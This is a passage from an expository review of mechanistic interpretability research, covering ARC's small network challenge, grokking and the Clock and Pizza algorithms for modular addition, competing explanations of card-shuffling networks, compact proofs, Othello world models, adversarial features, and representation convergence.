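ARC invited other people to try, and some of its readers made progress. One found a formula for units 1, 6, 7 and 8. Let M be the largest number so far, S the second-largest, and δ the number of steps since the largest arrived. The activation of each unit is then close to

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × S

with S counted as 0 if it is negative. The values of a and b are different for each unit and change smoothly as δ grows. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the activations, though only about 95% for some groups of inputs. The reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

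Another reader, Martin Keane, concentrated on the position. He found that the 16 activations, treated as a point in space, move along a spiral with each step. The point's angle at the end of the list depends on how long ago a number arrived, and the output weights turn this angle into scores for the ten positions. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. The spiral resembles the circles that other researchers found in language models that add. It is a natural way to store a position in a few continuous quantities, but few people trying to find the second-largest number in a list would think of using an angle.

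Keane also replaced every number except the largest two with zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The mistakes therefore seem to come from the other eight numbers interfering with an otherwise perfect method. Switching off almost any single unit made the accuracy much worse, so the network has few spare units. This is probably why it is so hard to understand. With only 16 units, most have to contribute to several calculations at once, whereas each unit in a larger network could contribute to just one.

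By ARC's standard, none of this is a complete explanation yet. The formula and the spiral describe patterns that the readers saw when they ran the network on inputs, but ARC wants someone to deduce those patterns from the weights and then use them to calculate the accuracy. Keane has moved towards this by noticing that the set of active units is fairly stable after a large number arrives. Once that set is known, ReLU makes no further difference, and several steps combine into a single multiplication. However, he needs a different multiplication for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy, and an explanation with so many cases begins to look like checking regions one by one.

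ARC's standard is also much higher than recognition usually requires. People can understand how a bicycle works without being able to predict how often its rider will fall off. Someone who understood the running maximum, the spiral and the adjustment for order would have a good idea of why the network usually succeeds, even if they could not derive the 95.3% figure. They would still not understand its errors, which may have no tidy explanation. This gap would matter little for a network that ranks ten numbers, but it would matter for one whose rare mistakes are dangerous.

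None of the features found to date is alien. The largest number seen so far and the time since it arrived are everyday ideas, and the spiral takes only school geometry to understand. Several units still have no good description and could encode an unfamiliar concept, but it would have to fit into a few dozen weights.

### Attempts since January 2026

ARC has since announced new estimation methods and a public contest, but no solution for the 432-parameter network. Most of this work concerns networks with random weights, which are easier to analyse because their irregularities tend to average out, whereas the irregularities in a trained network may be the algorithm. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as a key challenge, and suggests that a method for them will probably need a record of the training as well as the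 final weights. If so, some of what someone needs to understand a network's performance is difficult or impossible to recover from its weights alone.

The contest gave entrants random networks with 32 layers of 256 units and asked them to predict the networks' average outputs using a fixed amount of computation. One entrant, jamesrahenry, reports in *predicting a network without running* that AI agents ran most of the experiments in nearly all of the later write-ups, while people directed and checked them. In the contest's first phase, methods based on sampling still did better than formulas alone.

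The write-ups also describe a correction that nobody understands, even though it is a single number. Two teams independently found that multiplying a standard formula's answer by about 0.992 made the result roughly three times better. They arrived at the number by trial and error, and according to jamesrahenry nobody can derive it. It may well have a simple explanation, but the explanation isn't apparent from the number itself.

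### Larger networks that were easier to read

The smallest networks have not always been the easiest to understand, since people have decoded several that are larger than ARC's. In 2024, Michaud, Liao and colleagues introduced a program in *Opening the AI black box* that automatically translates trained recurrent networks into Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 for which the language model GPT-4 could not write working code itself.

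Their program turns a network into a finite-state machine, a table that lists a limited number of internal states and the rules for moving between them. This suits tasks such as adding binary digits, where the network only has to remember something like whether to carry a 1. A reader then has only two cases to name, however many weights the network uses to store them. Finding the second-largest number is different, because the numbers can take any value and the activations vary continuously with them.

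The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, set a puzzle about a transformer that counts how many different letters appear in a sequence of ten, each chosen from a to j. The transformer has 9,600 parameters, more than 20 times as many as ARC's unsolved network, and made no mistakes on a held-out test set. In *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a solver claims that the network divides the ten letters into four main groups and has a separate mechanism for each. If the solver is right, the network's algorithm is longer and harder to follow than the single rule a person would write and apply to every letter, but a reader can still work through it one group at a time.

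## How modular addition networks were decoded and the explanations revised

Networks that do clock arithmetic are larger than the Bau Lab's letter-counting transformer, and researchers have spent more time studying them than almost any other trained network. Researchers have worked out most of the algorithm these networks learn, and have corrected their explanation several times.

In modular addition, the total goes back to zero when it reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1, because 13 is one more than 12. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 is 7.

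### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of modular arithmetic and similar operations. Each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so the networks had to learn from the examples how the numbers were related.

In one experiment, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it got almost all of those examples right, but it did no better than chance on the other half. A network that has memorised its examples behaves like this, and most people would have stopped training at that point. They continued, and after about 100,000 steps the network began to get unseen examples right. After nearly a million steps, it got almost all of them right. They called this late improvement grokking.

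The researchers did not know what had changed inside the network, or why it took so long. One clue was that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to training. Another came from plotting the networks' output weights. In a network trained on modular addition, joining each number to the one 8 higher produced a loop. The plot suggested that the network had found some structure in the numbers, but did not show how it used that structure to add.

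### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published an explanation a year later in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113 and worked out how it added. Most researchers now call its method the Clock algorithm, because the idea is the same as adding hours on a 12-hour clock.

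Each hour on a clock face is a turn of 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. These are (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It then combines them using the cosine identity that language models may also use to add, together with its counterpart for sines:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

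sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 10 + 3, the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the sine is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of the point at 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate rule for starting again after 12, because angles repeat every 360 degrees.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

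where a and b are the two inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. In the clock example, the right answer, 1, scores 1. The answers on either side, 12 and 2, score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart, and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network is less vulnerable to small errors because it uses several circles, as the language models that add do. Its five circles place neighbouring numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far apart, and these multiples are called frequencies.

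At frequency 14, neighbouring answers are about 45 degrees apart, so they are easy to distinguish. But eight such steps make almost a full turn, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on this circle. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

### Evidence from inside the network

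Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant in the network's input weights, and later parts of the network used five of them. If the network had treated its input numbers as unrelated symbols, the weights would have contained a mixture of all 56.

They also found the trigonometric identities in the activations. At frequency 41, for example, the quantity that the output weights read from the hidden units was close to

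44.8 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 44.8 sin(wa) sin(wb)

This is 44.8 times the formula for the cosine of the sum. A single wave that depended only on a + b accounted for 97% of the variation in this quantity.

The researchers then changed parts of the network to see whether its error on the task changed as the Clock algorithm predicts.

| Change to the network | Effect on its error |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that each use one frequency | Rises by 3% |
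| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten cosines and sines that the output weights read from the hidden units | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten cosines and sines | Becomes worse than random guessing |

The network therefore depended on the five frequencies, and most of what remained was making it slightly worse.

The same analysis explained much of grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved copies of the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well they performed without them. The network spent its first 1,400 passes through the training data memorising. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the Clock algorithm, while its accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy improved suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. Weight decay favours the Clock algorithm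 because it needs smaller weights than a memorised table.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. Researchers used this view to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked goes back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples, and then observed it. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, focus instead on the overall size of the weights. They eliminated grokking in arithmetic tasks and produced it in tasks with images, text and molecules, so delayed generalisation is not limited to solutions that use circles and angles.

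Researchers are still working on the details. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) develops a theory of grokking for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies similar networks that add modulo 97, including some trained with up to 30% of the answers deliberately wrong. According to its title, the algorithmic structure appears before grokking, which is the order Nanda and colleagues reported.

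### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock algorithm must multiply a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention makes this easy because it multiplies information from the inputs by weights that also depend on the inputs. A layer of ReLU units cannot multiply its inputs directly.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 59 with its attention held constant. It still reached perfect accuracy and represented the numbers on circles, but it did not use the Clock algorithm. With the Clock, the right answer's score should not depend on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, but in this network it depended strongly on that distance.

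Zhong and colleagues worked out that the network averages the two points, which gives the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the long brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum of the inputs. The part in front of it sets how far the midpoint is from the centre, and depends only on their difference. (If it is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre.)

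On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way out from the centre. The midpoints of 11 and 2, and of 12 and 1, are at the same angle but further out. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, directly opposite. All these pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. To add two numbers, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to.

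It does this by doubling the midpoint's angle. Doubling 15 degrees gives 30, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same position, 1 o'clock. ReLU units can double an angle approximately because two of them can compute an absolute value, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and for any angle t

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

A similar formula gives the sine. For 10 and 3, the two formulas give an angle of about 27 degrees. The nearest hour is 1, at 30 degrees, so the answer is right even though the doubling is not exact. The resulting score for each answer is the Clock score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

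|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

That extra factor is the algorithm's weakness. On a clock, 10 and 4 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line, and all the answers score zero. The same happens with 11 and 5, so the algorithm can't tell the two pairs apart, even though 10 + 4 is 2 and 11 + 5 is 4.

A second circle, on which each hour is a turn of 60 degrees, can solve the problem. On this circle 10 and 4 both land at 240 degrees, and so does their midpoint, as far from the centre as possible. Zhong and colleagues found circles of this kind in their network, with a rule that gives the highest score to the answer opposite the midpoint on the original clock. The point opposite 240 degrees is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is correct. The rule is poor in general. The midpoint of 10 and 10 is also at 240 degrees, so the rule would give 2 again,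 when the correct answer is 8.

In the finished network these extra circles made little difference. Zhong and colleagues think they mattered early in training and that weight decay later suppressed them. By the end, the network mostly relied on having three ordinary circles with different frequencies. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but two numbers that differ by 26 are 177 degrees apart on the network's first circle, which is close enough to cause trouble. On its other two circles, they are about 116 and 140 degrees apart, so the midpoints are far enough from the centre to give a usable score. With only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With all six it got every sum right. (Zhong and colleagues give two figures for the three main circles alone, 91.4% and 99.7%.)

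The evidence that this network used the Pizza algorithm is strong. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They then trained many networks with different amounts of attention. Those with more attention tended to learn the Clock and those with less the Pizza, with a fairly sudden change between the two. Some networks may combine both.

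Both kinds of network always gave the right answer, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers alone. The Clock explanation was wrong for many networks of this sort.

### Inside the ReLU layer

Neither account fully explained the middle of the network. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the hidden units' activations contained the cosine and sine of the sum, but not how ReLU units computed them. For a network with no attention, Zhong and colleagues could describe the layer exactly only by recording its output for every possible input in a table, which doesn't explain how the layer produces those outputs.

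Yip and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on this step. They found that the layer approximates an integral, the exact area under a curve, in much the same way as a student estimates the area by adding up thin rectangles. Suppose a network has one unit for every direction φ around the circle. Each unit measures how far the midpoint lies in its own direction and passes the result through ReLU. The output weights then multiply each unit's activation by a wave and add up the results. For a midpoint in direction t, the total is

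∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc)

Since 2t is the angle of a + b, the right-hand side is the Clock score times a constant. A real network has only a few dozen units for each frequency, so it adds up a few dozen rectangles. The formula with two absolute values is a very rough version with four units pointing in four directions.

An integral of this kind would be hard to recognise from any single unit, because each unit is active when the midpoint lies roughly in its direction, which looks like a rule of thumb. Only the units' combined output is a rotation. Language models that add may combine their units in the same way.

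Researchers have also revised their description of the individual units. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), later work found that single waves fit the first-layer units better than the products of waves that Nanda and colleagues had described, and that the products appear in deeper layers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) revisits how a trained network combines its waves to get exact answers, with experiments and a theory.

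### Two explanations for shuffling cards

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks. Turning a clock hand by 10 hours and then by 3 has the same effect as turning it by 1, and shuffling five cards twice has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a complete set of moves like this a group. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and networks trained to name the single shuffle equivalent to any two also grok.

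Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks use a general form of the Clock algorithm. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can describe a movement, such as a rotation, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for making one movement after the other. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each of the two shuffles, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. The Clock is the simplest case because the cosines and sines it uses make up the matrix for a rotation on a flat surface.

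Their evidence resembled Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the Clock. In their main network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The input weights used only 17 of 120 dimensions. Sixteen of these matched the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix, and the last recorded whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, the network did worse than random guessing. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven different groups, although the matrices they used varied between runs.

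Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every unit sorted shuffles into cosets, which here are sets of shuffles with something in common, such as all those that move the card in place 5 to place 1. They found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, apart from the single number that marks a shuffle as odd or even.

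One of their examples is a unit that tests whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place j. The second shuffle takes the card from some place m and puts it in place 1. The card ends up in place 1 only if j and m are the same. The unit's weights give each possible place a number:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
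| Number for j, from the first shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for m, from the second shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The unit adds the two numbers. If j and m are both 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If j is 2 and m is 1, the total is −2 + 4 = 2, and the unit is active. If the unit is active, then, the card did not end up in place 1. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs other units with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, and a full set of such tests identifies the shuffle.

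Both explanations fit most of the evidence because they predict much the same scores, so a researcher could not tell from the scores alone which method a network had used. With the 4 × 4 matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found, comparing two shuffles gives the number of cards that both put in the same place, minus one. A network that uses cosets counts the cosets that the right answer and a candidate share, which gives much the same result.

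Stander and colleagues therefore looked for an experiment that could distinguish between the explanations. If a unit detects mismatches and ReLU hides half of them, replacing ReLU with an absolute value should improve the network. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this improvement. When they tried the replacement on 128 networks, the average error fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion.

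A clue had been available since 2022, when Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on shuffles and noticed that the weights formed clusters, each of which was a coset.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described something real but neither had explained how the units work together. Their own explanation is easiest to picture with four cards, one attached to each corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical faces. Every shuffle of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. Both a matrix and a list of where each corner goes describe that movement. For five cards, the shape has five corners and needs four dimensions.

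According to Wu and colleagues, the network's weights store the corners of such a shape, with at least one unit for each pair of corners. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that the weights came from matrices, and Stander and colleagues had noticed that shuffles that move a corner to the same place get the same number. Two sets of 4 × 4 matrices can represent shuffles of five cards, and the new account also explains why networks learn one set much more often than the other. The smallest shape for the common set has 5 corners and needs 25 units, while the smallest for the other has 10 corners and needs 100.

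### Proofs as a test of understanding

Wu and colleagues tested all these explanations with a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. A person who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with less work, much as someone who knows why the sum of two odd numbers is even doesn't have to check every pair.

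For card shuffling, the proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an ideal network that follows it exactly.
2. Work out the margin by which the ideal network's score for the right answer beats its score for any other.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal network's.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

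A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because if the real network doesn't follow the explanation, the difference in step 3 is large and the proof guarantees little or nothing. If the explanation is right, its symmetry greatly reduces the amount of checking needed. In Wu and colleagues' ideal network, every pair of shuffles has the same margin, so checking one pair is enough.

They trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. Testing all 14,400 pairs of shuffles took an average of 2.2 seconds per network and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. A proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy near 100% for about half the networks, but guaranteed nothing for the rest. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

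Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks for which their proof had failed did not fit the explanation. In some, a quantity that should have been the same throughout a circuit varied from unit to unit. Others lacked units for some pairs of corners, and the team suspects that these networks approximate the full sum the way Yip and colleagues' networks do. The team claims to understand only about half of the networks it trained. A less demanding test might not have revealed the problem, because all 100 networks had the features that both earlier teams had described.

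A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so a good but partial explanation can guarantee nothing. Gross and colleagues, who developed the method on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, had trouble with small errors that follow no pattern. Each error is harmless, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up. ARC had a similar problem with accumulating errors in its estimates for its 432-parameter network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple, and because they can test an explanation regardless of how it was found.

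### One scheme for the Clock and the Pizza

Cosets may also explain how networks perform modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem.

By the Chinese remainder theorem, a whole number from 0 to 14 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. To add 8 and 9 modulo 15, you can therefore add their remainders. Divided by 3, they leave 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Divided by 5, they leave 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or 2 after subtracting 5. The only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, which matches the result of adding 8 and 9 to get 17 and subtracting 15.

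The method doesn't work directly for a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, because a prime cannot be split into smaller factors. But a network can approximate it. At frequency 14 with a modulus of 113, numbers that are 8 apart almost coincide on the circle, so a unit that is active for 3 is also active for 11, 19 and 27, though less strongly at each step. It responds roughly to numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives a different set of likely answers, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so even a very large modulus requires few.

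They compare the Clock and the Pizza to the different machine code that two compilers can produce from the same program, and report that networks of every design they tested fit their general description. If they are right, networks that seemed to have learned different algorithms share the same one at a more general level. But that description leaves out a lot. Someone who knew only that the network combines approximate remainders could not predict that the Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

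### When several explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even extensive testing may not always eliminate one of two explanations for the same network. They trained networks on simple logic functions and kept the networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation and apply the tests interpretability researchers normally use.

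Many candidate explanations passed. Different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, and the same part could have several interpretations. The researchers also started with an algorithm, looked for its intermediate steps in the network, and altered activations to test the match. Several algorithms passed this test on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

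This can easily happen with logic functions. For example, a network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on could check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Alternatively, it could check separately whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on. Both procedures are correct, and the same network might contain activations that match the intermediate steps of each.

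In a similar case involving card shuffling, Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network for which they knew the coset explanation was wrong, and the results still supported it. Such tests can provide good evidence against an explanation, but much weaker evidence for one.

These results make it harder to say what counts as a faithful explanation. If the intermediate steps of two procedures both match the network's, it is unclear which one the network uses. Some of these conflicts may disappear once researchers understand more, as the dispute between matrices and cosets largely did. Others may be only differences in description, which is how McCracken and colleagues see the difference between Clock and Pizza. Méloux and colleagues could check every possibility because their networks were tiny, but researchers who study a large model usually stop at the first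 explanation that passes their tests and don't know how many others would.

### How much people now recognise

The Clock algorithm was published a year after the first report of grokking, and an explanation of what the ReLU layer does followed almost two years later. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 226,000 parameters, more than 500 times as many as the largest AlgZoo network that ARC seriously attempted.

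The network's size was less of a problem than it might seem because its parameters are highly repetitive. Most of its hundreds of hidden units do the same job, each for one of five frequencies. The researchers also had advantages they would not have with most networks. They knew exactly which function the network was computing, they could test every input, and all the mathematical theory they needed already existed.

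Once explained, the Clock and Pizza algorithms can be understood with school trigonometry. Finding them took Fourier analysis, which engineering students learn at university, and the work on shuffling needed the theory of groups and their matrices, which is mostly taught to mathematicians. Someone without this training could have studied the weights for years without recognising the algorithms. But these concepts were in textbooks long before anyone trained the networks, so they are not alien, even if most readers didn't know them.

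Even so, the explanation does not cover every network that can do the task. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy placed the numbers on clean circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Their definition of a circle was strict, so some of the other networks may be untidy versions of the Clock or the Pizza. In others, the numbers lay along a line or on a looping curve in three dimensions. McCracken and colleagues' scheme may describe these networks too, but Zhong and colleagues did not try to explain how the networks add.

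## Whether networks compute with concepts that people have

The researchers who worked out how neural networks do modular addition found mathematics they already knew. Networks that learn from games, photographs or text may rely on concepts that nobody has thought to look for. People who look for the wrong concepts can also mistake a familiar concept for an alien one.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

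In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as A4, and had to predict a legal next move. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board.

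The trained network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the board by using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations. The best linear probe misclassified 20.4% of squares as black, white or empty, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

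In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to classify each Othello disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours"), rather than as black or white. They found that the best linear probe for "black" and "white" was wrong 25.0% of the time, while the best one for "mine" and "yours" was wrong 0.4% of the time.

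A linear probe can fail if it is trained to detect black and white discs when the network represents them as the current player's and the opponent's. Suppose one activation is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and another is 1 when the current player is black and −1 when the current player is white. A disc is black exactly when the product of the two is 1. A weighted sum cannot compute that product, so a linear probe for colour fails, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The network's categories also suit the game, because a legal move has to trap the opponent's discs, whatever their colour.

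Nanda and colleagues then added a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations to change the owner of a disc on its internal board. The network's predictions now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. But the network's algorithm involves more than the board. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because a simpler rule works when few squares are empty.

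The representation had looked tangled because researchers described the board from a spectator's point of view. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Othello was also an easy case because researchers knew there was a board to find. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) looks for the board in several other language models, using new kinds of probe. Researchers have no such clear target when a model reads ordinary text.

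### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide better evidence of a real mismatch. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks that make these errors are often responding to real patterns, which help to predict the right label but mean nothing to people. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws in the network.

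They treat a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two possible labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the most damaging small alteration, δ, that anyone could make to each picture:

average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but tiny changes to the pixels can remove it. A faint texture might be an example. The presence of ears is fairly robust, because such small changes will not remove them.

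Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use non-robust features by building training sets that look completely mislabelled. For example, they chose the label "cat" for a photograph of a dog, then adjusted the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on such pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

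| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence comes from giving every image in a class the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from ears and tails will label real dogs as cats, so relying on visible features lowers its accuracy. A network trained on these labels still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. It can only have done so with patterns that people had not noticed.

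In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to withstand small alterations to images, then made pictures that kept only the features this network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced networks that classified photographs accurately and were also fairly resistant to such alterations.

Separately trained networks could learn the same non-robust features, which would explain why an alteration designed for one network often fools others. In a comparison of five network designs, those that learned most from the mislabelled-looking pictures were also the easiest to fool with alterations designed for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, nobody can expect an explanation of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful to how it works.

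Other researchers have qualified these claims. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples do come from flaws in the network. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels, because the alterations carry a little visible information about the label. His objection doesn't apply to the fixed labels, because there the visible features point to the wrong answer.

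*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether the patterns are useful for anything besides classification and concludes that they are not real features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise because networks crowd many features into too few units. People may also perceive the patterns better than they seem to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, from a choice of labels, which one a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images.

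A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily alien to them. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but people understand it and can measure it with instruments, and a computer can measure any pattern of pixels. However, people lack an account of what a given non-robust feature picks out. If it picks out thousands of weak correlations, it is hard to understand because no compact description of it exists. It would be an alien concept only if the correlations shared a unifying idea that other networks could use and people could not.

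### How far networks agree with one another

Networks seem to share a good deal besides non-robust features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. Huh and colleagues expect this because few representations work well for many tasks at once, and larger networks are more likely to find the best of them. The idea resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Huh and colleagues tried to measure the convergence.

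The units in two networks do not correspond, so comparing activations one by one would be meaningless. Huh and colleagues compare neighbourhoods instead. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the k items with the most similar activations in each model and counted how many were on both lists:

score = average of (items on both lists ÷ k)

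With 1,024 captioned pictures and k = 10, a picture of a lighthouse scores 0.2 if two of its ten nearest pictures have captions that are among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Better language models were more similar to vision models, and more detailed captions increased the similarity. However, the similarity scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

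They also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a model represents two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict, as measured by

log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If umbrellas and puddles each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.5%, the ratio in the brackets is 0.005 ÷ 0.0001 = 50. A model that learns from pictures and one that learns from sentences will find the same ratio, provided that both pictures and sentences record every event without loss. Real data fall short of this. Huh and colleagues accept that no sentence captures the sight of a solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech.

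Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence came from the way researchers measure similarity. Measures that compare the overall geometry of two sets of activations give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of units. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

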